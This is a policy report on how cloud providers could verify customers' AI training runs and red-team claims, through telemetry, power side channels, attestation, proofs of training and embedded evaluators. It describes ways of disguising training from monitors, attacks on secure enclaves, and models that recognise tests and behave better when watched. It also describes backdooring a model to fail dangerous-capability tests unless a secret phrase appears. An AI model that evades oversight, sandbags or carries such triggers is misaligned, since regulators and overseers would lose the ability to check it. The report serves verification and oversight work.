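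This result may not apply to Company A for two reasons. The largest machine in the experiment had eight chips, and Company A has 40,000. The study also assumed that a cloud customer does not control the host operating system. If Company A installs its own operating system on bare-metal servers, the readings may never reach the provider, or may reach it only through software that Company A can alter.

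Measuring electricity from outside the chip avoids that dependence. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) placed a probe on the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. The experiment covered 17 language models and 25 jobs unrelated to AI. A program trained on these readings distinguished AI training from answering requests and from other computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. Gargiulo found that the weight update at the end of each training cycle made training especially easy to recognise.

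A provider would not need a probe on every chip if power readings for a whole building were good enough. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests that idea on simulated data. Its method looks for the repeated rhythm of a training run in the building's total power draw and follows it as the tempo drifts. With at least two readings a second and a false alarm rate set at 1 percent, the method detected 96 percent or more of undisguised training runs that an operator had declared as work for users.

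Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways to disguise training, and seven failed. The strongest version of the other hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detection method still caught at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with this disguise took 93 to 267 percent more computing power. At Company A's prices, roughly doubling the computing power would cost well over $100 million more.

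These results are encouraging for a provider with bare-metal customers. But a simulation leaves out some irregularities of a real data centre, such as failing machines and several customers sharing a meter. A trial in a working one would be more convincing.

### Why accurate programs still raise many false alarms

When few jobs are large enough to report, a program that classifies 95 percent of jobs correctly can still be wrong about most of the jobs it flags. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 jobs, of which 10 are reportable, and its program misclassifies 5 percent of the reportable jobs and 5 percent of the rest. It will catch 9 or 10 of the reportable jobs but also flag about 50 of the other 990, so only about one flag in six will be correct.

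Lower error rates help, but less than one might hope. The table applies the rates from the 2026 experiments to the same 1,000 jobs. It is only illustrative, because those experiments tested whether a program could recognise training of any size, not whether it could recognise a reportable run.

| Error rates used | Reportable jobs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
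| 5% in both directions | 9 or 10 | About 50 | 16% |
| Rahman and Tajdari: 1.1% missed, 3.06% false alarms | About 10 | About 30 | 25% |
| Kimpson and colleagues: 4% missed, 1% false alarms | 9 or 10 | About 10 | 49% |

A false alarm may lead a provider to report an innocent company to a government. For this reason, Heim and colleagues think even a 5 percent error rate may be too high. A provider could set its program to raise an alarm only at high confidence, but the program would then miss more of the runs the regulator wanted to know about. Rahman and Tajdari expect regulators and providers to prefer different settings for the same program.

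Even a mediocre program could be useful if the provider checks its billing records first. Most jobs are far too small to be reportable, and the records can rule them out without guesswork. Suppose that only 40 of the 1,000 jobs had enough chips for long enough, including all 10 reportable ones. A program with 5 percent error rates would then produce one or two false alarms, and most of its alarms would be correct.

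Watching for longer also helps when mistakes are random, as the difference between five minutes and a day in the power simulation suggests. It won't help much with a legitimate job that always resembles training, such as a large scientific simulation. The program will probably keep misclassifying that job, and somebody will have to ask the customer about it.

### Jobs that are hard to classify

The methods work best on a single long run in which a model learns from a fixed body of data. Developers now also make heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives scores for its answers and adjusts its weights to score higher. Producing the answers uses the same kind of computing as serving users, so the telemetry can alternate between the patterns of training and serving or combine them. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong,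 Anthropic has clarified that its figures for Claude include reinforcement learning. A provider that counted only the parts of a job that resembled ordinary training would get a lower number than the developer.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and use may stop being a reliable basis for rules, because developers can improve a model's results by giving it more computing power while it answers, and because adapting existing models is becoming more effective. If Company A downloaded a capable model and adapted it, a correct finding that it had not done a large training run would reveal little about the adapted model's capabilities.

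Company A could train on some of its chips while others answered users' requests. Measurements for each server might let the provider separate the two uses, but a meter for the whole building would record only their sum. In either case, the bookings would still limit the combined total.

If a customer splits a run across several providers, each sees only its own share, which might be below the threshold even if the total is above it. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers estimate the speed of a customer's cluster as well as its total operations, since they can notice a very fast cluster before its total gets large. They also suggest that providers share information, though exchanging details about customers could raise antitrust problems.

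Heim and colleagues expected such splitting to be difficult because they thought each new generation of models would need about ten times as much computing power as the last. If the threshold was slightly above the current generation, a developer training the next generation would have to divide its run among more than ten providers, and few companies can supply clusters of the required size. That argument is weaker now, because a run slightly above the threshold could be split between two providers so that each part falls below it, and Anthropic's figures show that a developer can reach the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations.

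### The industry's claim that it cannot see workloads

Trade associations told the US government in 2024 that providers lacked the information it wanted. USCBC wrote that they "generally do not have visibility into their customers' workloads for privacy and security reasons." SIIA's *Comment of the Software & Information Industry Association to interim final rule* (2024) made the stronger claim that providers had no access to workloads. It added that customers' content was encrypted and that customers usually considered their training data and methods commercial secrets. Both associations have members who would bear the cost of reporting, and SIIA warned that customers might move to foreign competitors.

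In interviews, however, providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already collected cluster and server measurements and used them to understand customers' workloads so they could improve their services. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have published research of this kind, and some of the data is public. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2023 energy-planning study of part of Microsoft's cloud, which found that power use differed systematically between training and answering requests.

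Much of the disagreement comes from the word "workload". If it means the customer's code, data and model, the associations are right about ordinary rentals. USCBC is also right that providers cannot evaluate what a customer's model is capable of. But encryption does not hide how many chips a customer rents, how long it rents them or how much electricity they use. A provider can use its billing records to calculate an upper limit on the number of operations, and it can often work out the type of job if it has suitable telemetry and the customer is not trying hard to disguise it.

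A provider may also have measurements that nobody has ever checked for training runs. For example, it may keep power readings for a few engineers who look for faulty machines. It could then sincerely say that it does not know what customers are doing. To produce the information a regulator wants, it would have to pay to label records, test a detection program on its own hardware and employ people to follow up the alarms.

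SIIA concluded that the customer should supply the required information because the provider cannot see it. This is reasonable for training data and methods, but less persuasive for the size of a run. A customer that wants to avoid scrutiny has a reason to understate the size, and the provider has billing records that the customer cannot easily change.

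## Training details that only the customer can supply

Measurements from outside Company A's machines show how much computing it did and, often, that it was training a model, but very little about the model itself. Heim and colleagues concluded that, without direct access to the customer's code and data, a provider cannot currently verify details such as the type of training data.

| Detail | Closest evidence the provider has | What only Company A can add |
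|---|---|---|
| Training data | The volume of data that entered the cluster | What the data contains and where it came from |
| Model design | Traffic and memory patterns, which may resemble those of known designs | The number of weights and how they fit together |
| Purpose | Whatever the company wrote when it opened the account | What it wants the model for |
| Planned end date | The last day of the rental | When training will finish, and whether it will continue elsewhere |
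| Whether several jobs form one model | The dates of each job and the servers it used | Whether a later job started from an earlier job's weights |
| What the finished model can do | An upper limit on the operations used to train it | Test results, if it has any |

Whether a training run is large enough to report can depend on whether several jobs trained the same model. Suppose Company A trains for 44 days, pauses for two and trains for another 44. At 34 percent utilisation, each job takes about 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If the jobs trained two separate models, each model is about halfway to the 10²⁶ threshold in the revoked executive order. If the second job started from the weights the first one saved, the resulting model took 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations and exceeds the threshold. The provider's measurements would look much the same in both cases.

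Developers have commercial reasons to keep most of these details to themselves. SIIA says that even the volume of training data is usually sensitive. A competitor that knew which mixture of data and settings worked could skip many of the failed experiments that led to it, and the cloud provider may itself be that competitor. A list of data sources could also help copyright holders decide whom to sue. Developers therefore have strong reasons to withhold their data and methods, but rather weak ones to withhold a planned end date, which gives a competitor little to copy.

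### Declarations, consistency checks and proofs

A provider can have three levels of assurance about what a customer tells it. With a bare declaration, the provider relies entirely on the customer's honesty. With a checked declaration, the provider has compared the statement with its own measurements and found them consistent. With a proof, someone who distrusts the customer can confirm the statement.

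If Company A wrote only that its model learned from licensed books and public web pages, it would be making a bare declaration. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists more specific training claims that a developer can record, including the versions of its datasets and training scripts, its main settings, the type of chip, and the start and end times. The developer then signs the claims and ties them to a digital fingerprint of the finished model file. This stops it from later attaching the same claims to a different model, and gives investigators specific statements to hold it to. But the signature only identifies who made the claims and which file they concern, so Company A could still sign false ones.

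To check a declaration about size, the provider can use a rule of thumb. Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each weight takes part in about two operations on the forward pass and four on the backward pass, so:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Suppose Company A declares that it trained a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. That training would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which its cluster could perform in less than six days. If the telemetry shows all 40,000 chips training together for 80 days, they performed about 15 times as many operations, so the declaration either is false or leaves out most of the work.

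Suppose Company A declares 400 billion weights and 39 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches 80 days of training almost exactly. It would match just as well if a tenth of those tokens came from research on making viruses more transmissible and Company A had declared them as novels. Telemetry can't expose that lie, because a chip does the same arithmetic on both kinds of text. The declared numbers could also be wrong, since 200 billion weights and 78 trillion tokens give the same total. The check is looser still for models that use only a fraction of their weights for each token. One model tested in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) has about 229 billion weights but uses 6 billion at a time.

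The provider can check other declarations only later. If Company A says on the first day that training will end on day 60, the provider has to wait until day 61 to find out whether the chips are still training.

### How confidential computing works

Proof usually starts with confidential computing, which means running work in a protected part of a chip that the cloud provider cannot read. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that it separates three roles: the cloud provider runs the chip, the chip's manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data. On a server with AI chips, the process has four steps:

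1. **Protected execution.** The server's main processor creates a virtual machine and encrypts its memory with keys that the provider's software never holds. The AI chip starts in a matching mode, and the two encrypt the data they exchange.
2. **Measurement.** As the machine starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads. This is a short number that changes if anyone alters any part of the software.
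3. **Signed report.** Whoever wants to check the machine, known as the verifier, sends it a new random number. The hardware puts that number and the fingerprints into a report and signs it with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. The random number prevents Company A from submitting an old report.
4. **Verification.** The verifier confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip and compares the fingerprints with the expected ones. Intel describes a service in which Nvidia compares evidence from its chips with stored "golden measurements", while Intel separately verifies the main processor.

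By default, the signed report, called an attestation, covers less than a regulator would want. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists items such as the versions of the chip's driver and firmware, and whether the measurements and the random number match. A user who examined Nvidia's published code reached a similar result in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a post on the company's developer forum. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes reports that cover the virtual machine's startup software, firmware and hardware configuration. A government that received these reports from Company A would know that the chips were genuine and in protected mode, but not what they were training.

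The report can cover the training itself only if the software that the hardware has measured also fingerprints the training program and data and adds those fingerprints to the report. *PAL\*M* (2026) presents a framework for doing this across main processors and AI chips. It uses a type of fingerprint that software can update while processing a large dataset piece by piece.

### What a valid report leaves open

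With these additions, an attestation can prove that a certain program ran on a certain chip with certain data. But a fingerprint does not describe what the code does, so Company A would still have to show the code to the verifier or to a reviewer both sides trust.

A developer could fool even a reviewer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) from the research institute RAND, describes a program that appears to train a model but actually replaces its weights with values prepared elsewhere, which the developer hides in the supposed training data. The attestation would still be valid, because the program did run. Baker and colleagues suggest testing whether the code has the structure of ordinary training and whether the data moves through the chips as expected, but they list the reliable detection of such tricks among the unsolved problems.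 A fingerprint of the dataset, like a fingerprint of the code, doesn't reveal the contents, so somebody has to inspect the data to know whether it contains novels or virology.

A valid report also doesn't cover other runs. Company A could obtain attestations for 20 jobs and hand over 19. Baker and colleagues propose that each chip keep a secure count of the attestations it has produced. They also propose that each attestation include the computing time the job used, so that a verifier can compare the sum with the total available. The provider's bookings would supply that total. If Company A's attestations account for 60 million of its 86.4 million chip-hours, the other 26.4 million remain unexplained.

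That total covers only the chips Company A rented from this provider. Company A might have trained the model further on another company's cluster, or on its own chips. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared data centres as a separate task, which whistleblowers or intelligence agencies might carry out.

### What the provider loses

Confidential computing became popular with customers because it hides their work from the cloud provider, and it does this whether or not the customer agrees to prove anything. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's detailed profiling of chip activity turns off in protected mode and that the most precise timers become unreliable. Nvidia designed it this way because these readings could leak information about the protected work. A provider that hoped to count operations from measurements inside the chip might therefore lose some of its best evidence.

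The provider would still have bookings and power readings. In the training tests, chips in protected mode drew slightly less power because they spent more time waiting for data. A provider that uses power readings to recognise training would probably need to collect new examples from machines in this mode.

So a government that encouraged confidential computing without requiring attestations could end up knowing less about Company A than before. The provider would benefit only if the customer had agreed, preferably before the rental began, to share reports that cover its training program.

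### Cost and security on current chips

Company A's H100s belong to the first generation of Nvidia chips with confidential computing, but according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), they do not encrypt their own memory or the direct links between chips. Researchers disagree about how much the unencrypted memory matters. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, trust the memory because it sits inside the chip's package, where it is difficult to tamper with. The unencrypted links are a bigger problem for a training run because the chips constantly exchange results.

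Lee and colleagues studied how much encrypting those exchanges would slow training by emulating protected training on up to four chips. At each training step, the chips pass their results around a ring, and each chip must encrypt what it sends, then decrypt and check what it receives. The number of exchanges grows with the number of chips. On four chips, training took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the largest model, a version of GPT-2. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced that to 3.03 times, which would stretch Company A's 90 days to about nine months.

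Newer chips slow down much less because they encrypt the links in hardware. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, trained a model with 41 billion weights on eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Protected mode lengthened each training step from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, or by 13 percent. With 8-bit numbers, the slowdown was 24 percent, because the arithmetic took less time but the encrypted exchanges did not.

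All eight chips were in one server, and Company A's 40,000 would fill 5,000 servers of that size. Protected mode blocks the usual direct transfer between the network and an AI chip, so data moving between servers must pass through both servers' main processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the delay. Nvidia says its Vera Rubin system extends protection to a full rack of 72 chips, but 40,000 chips would still fill more than 550 racks. In June 2026, the programme of the CC Summit (2026), a confidential computing conference, listed Nvidia to discuss the challenge of attesting dozens of chips as a single system.

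The protection can also fail. Schneier describes an attack called TEE.fail, in which the attacker places a small device between a memory chip and its slot and takes control of the operating system. After about three minutes, the protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia are no longer trustworthy. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new firmware, but hardware flaws usually remain until the chip is replaced.

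Manufacturers designed this technology for customers who distrust their cloud provider. A government would use it to check on the customer, so the customer might be the one cheating. On a bare-metal server, Company A controls the operating system and the provider controls access to the building, so an attack like TEE.fail would probably require both to cooperate. A developer with its own data centre could carry out the attack alone. Attestations from rented chips may therefore deserve more confidence than those from chips the developer owns, if the cloud company is independent of the developer.

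### Proving what a model learned from

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, approached the problem without special hardware. They defined proof-of-training-data as any procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier that certain data produced certain weights. Their own version would work like this for Company A:

1. Before training, Company A combines fingerprints of all its data into a single number. That number determines the model's random starting weights and the order in which it will see the data. Changing one document would change the whole order, which makes it extremely hard to invent a second dataset that fits the same run.
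2. During training, Company A regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints.
3. Afterwards, it gives the verifier the data, the code, the settings and all the checkpoints.
4. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint shows traces of the data that Company A says came just before it.
5. The verifier repeats a few stretches of training, from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the results. They need to be close but not identical, since hardware introduces small random differences.

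The fourth step relies on a habit of language models: for a while, they are unusually good at predicting text they have just trained on. Choi and colleagues measure this as:

memorisation = average error on unseen text − error on the declared text

If Company A used a batch of documents, the score for those documents should jump at the next checkpoint. The verifier needs to test only about 1 percent of the data, which takes about 1.3 percent of the computing used in the original training. Repeating stretches of training takes additional computing.

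In experiments on GPT-2 and other small models, these tests exposed records that joined two different runs, checkpoints that training had not produced, and data that the developer claimed to have used but had skipped. Undeclared data was harder to catch, because the verifier cannot test for documents it does not know about. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5 percent computer code to one stretch of training, the memorisation test showed nothing unusual, but the weights had moved suspiciously far, and repeating that stretch confirmed the deception. They concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few places would escape detection. A serious gap is that their method does not work for reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily, because the model generates the data during training and nobody can fix the order in advance.

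The verifier receives Company A's data, code and weights, which the company wants to protect. A leak from the verifier would be as damaging as a theft from Company A itself. Choi and colleagues suggest running the tests on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, and giving the verifier only fingerprints outside it. A cloud provider with its own AI models would be a poor choice of verifier, however well it secured the cluster.

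*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that does more of the checking during training. Liu and Sharma designed it to help researchers trust one another's results, but a regulator could ask similar questions. At each weight update, the software records fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after, then signs the record and links it to the previous one. It also reruns a random sample of updates, 1 percent in their tests. At that rate, if *k* updates are false, the chance of missing all of them is about 0.99ᵏ. The software would nearly always miss a single false update, but its chance of missing all 300 false updates would be only about 5 percent. A verifier can use the finished record to ask whether a particular document was in the training data.

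On a model with 2 billion weights and two chips, this added at most 19 percent to training time and 11 percent to memory use. Liu and Sharma did not test larger models. Their verifier also needs the starting state and the finished weights, which Company A may refuse to hand over. The recording software runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume the developer cannot forge or modify it. That assumption seems optimistic if the developer is a well-funded company with months to try.

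Zero-knowledge proofs avoid both kinds of trust. They show mathematically that somebody did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data in it, and they don't depend on a chip's security. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) review how long they take in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. Anyone can check such a proof in seconds or less, but producing it is very slow. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving a single step of fine-tuning (adjusting a small part of an existing model) takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

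*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by proving less. The developer commits to its finished weights, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main calculations took 131 seconds, and this time does not depend on how long the training lasted. Company A could use this method to prove its model's score without revealing the weights, but the auditor would learn nothing certain about the training data or methods.

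The table applies the measured overheads to Company A's $173 million rental. This assumes the overheads would stay the same on 40,000 chips, which nobody has shown.

| Method | Measured overhead | Added cost for a run like Company A's |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation tests (Choi and colleagues) | 1.3% | $2 million, paid by the verifier |
| Confidential computing on eight B200s (Asad and Grunseid) | 13% | $22 million |
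| Signed training records (Liu and Sharma) | Up to 19% | Up to $33 million |
| Confidential computing on four emulated chips, after tuning (Lee and colleagues) | 203% | $351 million |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step (Xia and colleagues) | About 100,000% | About $173 billion |

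## Red-team results

Proofs of training concern what happened on Company A's chips. A red-team result also involves a judgement about what a model can do, and two competent teams can judge the same model differently.

Suppose Company A tells its provider that it red-teamed its finished model and that the model could not help a novice make a biological weapon. A regulator might want to check four claims in this statement: that somebody ran the tests, that they tested the finished model, that they tried hard enough, and that the tests had the reported result.

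| Claim | What the provider could see | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody ran the tests | Chips answering requests, as they do for ordinary users | The testers' own records, or a signed report from protected hardware |
| They tested this version | On bare-metal servers, nothing; in some managed services, where and when the customer saved a model | A fingerprint of the tested weights that matches the released ones |
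| They tried hard enough | Nothing useful | The prompts, tools and time used, and the testers' qualifications |
| The tests had this result | Nothing | The model's answers and the method of scoring them |

Heim and colleagues also count model evaluations among the details that a provider cannot currently verify from outside.

### Testing looks like ordinary use

During most tests, a model answers questions just as it does for a user, so the chips perform the same forward pass. A program that classifies workloads could correctly identify the job as answering requests, but the provider still wouldn't know whether they came from a biologist testing the model or from students doing homework. Some testers also retrain a model briefly to see whether hidden abilities emerge, which would look like a small training job.

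Tests also use very little computing power. Suppose Company A's model has 400 billion weights and answers 10,000 test questions, reading and writing 5,000 tokens for each. At two operations per weight per token, the test takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. At the efficiency assumed for training, that is 33 of the rental's 86.4 million chip-hours. Even if the chips worked a hundred times less efficiently, the test would use only about 0.004 percent of the rental. Company A could just as easily run it on one server rented from somebody else.

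Outside testers may never access the developer's cluster directly. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it sent requests over the internet through an API (a programming interface), as paying customers do. A cloud provider might notice requests arriving from an evaluator's network but could not tell from the traffic what the evaluator asked or how the model answered.

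A provider could occasionally show that a claim about testing was false. If Company A said it had tested its finished model on the rented cluster, but all 40,000 chips were training until the last minute of the rental, the provider would have good reason to doubt the claim. If Company A replied that it had copied the weights out and tested them elsewhere, the provider could check only whether enough data had left the cluster to include the weights.

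### Why a full report can still mislead

If Company A gave its provider the complete test report, the provider would have to judge whether the testers had tried hard enough, which depends partly on how many attempts they made. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2 percent of attempts, 200 attempts have a 98 percent chance of producing at least one success. Ten attempts have only an 18 percent chance, so a team that stopped after ten could truthfully report that the model had never succeeded.

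Better prompts and tools can matter as much as more attempts. A model that cannot find a software flaw from a written description may find it when it can run the software and read the error messages. METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and expected it to score higher with more effort to draw out its abilities, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. A low score from a short test may therefore understate a model's abilities.

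The testers also have to decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. Testing with safeguards on shows what an ordinary user could get from the model, while testing with them off shows what the model is capable of. The latter matters more if someone steals the weights, because a thief can try to remove the safeguards. Company A's statement about biological weapons could be true with safeguards on and false with them off.

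Developers also keep changing a model while others are testing it. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors both early versions of o3 and the final release candidates. If assessors received only an early version, their results might not hold for the released model. A fingerprint of the weights would show whether the tested and released weights were identical. But the same weights can behave differently with new instructions, filters or tools, so a useful record has to identify the whole system.

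Even tests on the right version can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a final version could not have caught recent incidents that began much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception and related behaviour, adds that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally. It also warns that some models can recognise a test, which is called evaluation awareness, and may then behave better than they otherwise would.

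Researchers do not yet agree on what to measure for some dangers, and a cloud provider is poorly placed to settle the question. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on tests of their models' behaviour, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

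### What a usable record contains

METR's June 2026 account of its work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows what an evaluator can usefully record. METR (2026) lists what OpenAI provided:

- the final version of the model, and a "railfree" version, presumably one with some safeguards removed
- access to the model's raw chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer
- a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, for outside assessors
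- updated answers to an earlier METR questionnaire about risk

The account also names the test, version 1.1 of METR's Time Horizon suite of software tasks. METR uses the suite to estimate the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR warns that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how it chose to process the runs. A regulator who received only the estimate would not see this warning.

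METR also discloses limits on its independence. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. Because METR reached the model through an API, it presumably also had to rely on OpenAI to connect it to the right version. The evaluation still has value, and knowing these limits lets a reader see which parts rest on METR's own observations and which on OpenAI's word.

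If Company A supplied a record this detailed, its provider could pass on specific statements and the name of someone who could confirm them.

### Attested evaluation

An attested evaluation runs a fixed test on a fixed model inside protected hardware and releases only the score. It uses the signed reports that confidential computing produces. For Company A, it could work like this:

1. An evaluator writes the questions and a scoring program, and encrypts the questions so that Company A cannot train its model on them.
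2. Company A encrypts its weights, so that neither the evaluator nor the cloud provider can copy them.
3. The protected machine decrypts both and records fingerprints of the weights, the questions and all the software involved.
4. The model answers the questions, and the program scores them.
5. The machine releases the score in a signed report with the fingerprints, and erases the rest.

A regulator could then confirm that the test took place, that it used weights with a particular fingerprint, and that it produced that score. If Company A later released a model with a different fingerprint, the old report would not cover it.

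The computing cost would be small. At $2 per chip-hour, the 10,000-question test would cost about $66 if the chips worked as efficiently as they do in training, or $6,600 if they were a hundred times less efficient. If protected mode slowed the test by 13 percent, as it slowed training on the B200s, it would add less than $1,000 even to the higher estimate. Writing good questions and building reliable software around them would cost far more.

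The model is also too large to fit on one server with eight H100s if its weights are stored as 16-bit numbers. Its 400 billion weights would fill about 800 gigabytes, and the server has 640 gigabytes of chip memory. Company A would have to spread the model over two servers or shrink its weights to 8-bit numbers. If it shrank them only for the test, the tested model would differ slightly from the released one. Even within one server, the H100's unencrypted links would expose part of the model's computation. A server with eight B200s has encrypted links and more than enough memory.

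Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for secure chips. If the time grew in proportion to model size, the main calculations in Liang and colleagues' 2026 prototype would take a little over an hour for Company A's 400 billion weights. But the prototype proves only how well a model predicts a given text. It does not prove what happens in a test of hacking ability, where a model may write thousands of tokens of its own, run programs and respond to the results.

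Both methods work best when the evaluator can write the whole test in advance, which expert red-teamers usually cannot do. OpenAI describes its work with independent laboratories as open-ended testing, in which outside teams apply their own methods. For GPT-5, these teams examined, among other things, whether the model could plan laboratory work or deceive its overseers. A biologist doing such work reads an answer, notices that the model has avoided a step, and asks about that step in another way. The biologist has to see the answers, so the protected machine must release more than a score. The hardware could sign a transcript of the conversation, but the signature would not show whether the questions were good.

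Company A could also cheat on an attested test without tampering with the hardware. It might train the model to answer dangerous questions badly unless the prompt contained a secret phrase. The model would score low on the test and the signed report would be genuine, but anyone who knew the phrase could still use the dangerous ability. An expert with access to the training records would be more likely to discover this than someone running a fixed list of questions.

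### Evaluators inside the company

Two developers began giving outside evaluators that kind of access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had "employee-like access". Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The evaluators instead examine the information and share their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic also says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

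Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the EconoTimes article, Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, cautions that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

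METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, shows how redaction can work. Under the review's terms, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether any finding depended significantly on it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low. However, it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the company's own early-warning threshold, which METR thought the models might already have crossed.

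Readers still have to trust METR about whatever Anthropic removed. Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British Parliament, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of a related METR report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused for Anthropic on December 4 because the missing information could help other developers move faster, but accepted that the refusal "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, then asked for a confidential copy by December 11. A developer that will not show such material to a national parliament is unlikely to give it to a cloud company that may also be a competitor.

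OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the programme appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

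Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for further access. Transluce takes no payment and controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one such model. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

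Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. The blogger Mowshowitz quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

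METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. It can sample versions of the model from different stages of the run and choose its own priorities within the agreed scope. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work, which seems fair. A regulator should give less weight to a report as a check on a developer if it was written mainly to help that developer.

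Embedded evaluators can judge whether earlier testers tried hard enough, and they can follow a model through training instead of relying on one version. Attested tests are weakest on these two points. But a regulator has to trust the evaluators' skill and independence, and the developer still influences what they see and publish. Combining the methods would help, since protected hardware could confirm which model is being tested while the evaluators decide how to test it.

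These agreements are voluntary, and Company A has no equivalent. It could hire its own evaluator, but its provider would learn of the work only if Company A or the evaluator chose to disclose it.

### What a provider could hold

A provider could reasonably hold a short certificate, signed by the evaluator, confirming that an assessment exists. For Company A, it might contain:

- the evaluator's name, and who paid for the work
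- a fingerprint of the tested weights, and whether the safeguards were on
- the dates of the tests
- the broad subjects covered, such as biology or cyberattacks
- whether the developer could edit, redact or block the report
- who keeps the full report

The provider could check some of this without any expertise in red-teaming. It could ask the evaluator to confirm that the certificate was genuine, and it could compare the test dates with its own measurements. If the tests ended on day 20 of the rental and the chips went on training until day 80, the certificate could not cover the finished model. In a managed service where the provider was allowed to read the saved model, it could also compare fingerprints.

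The certificate would be only as reliable as the evaluator, and Company A could hire a lenient one. A cloud company should not have to decide which evaluators are competent, so a government could publish a list of those it accepts. Evaluators could also state the conditions they worked under, as Transluce plans to do using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

It would be safer to leave the result off the certificate. Readers could not tell from a bare "pass" what choices produced it, and thieves could use a list of customers whose models failed a biological-weapons test to decide which weights to steal.

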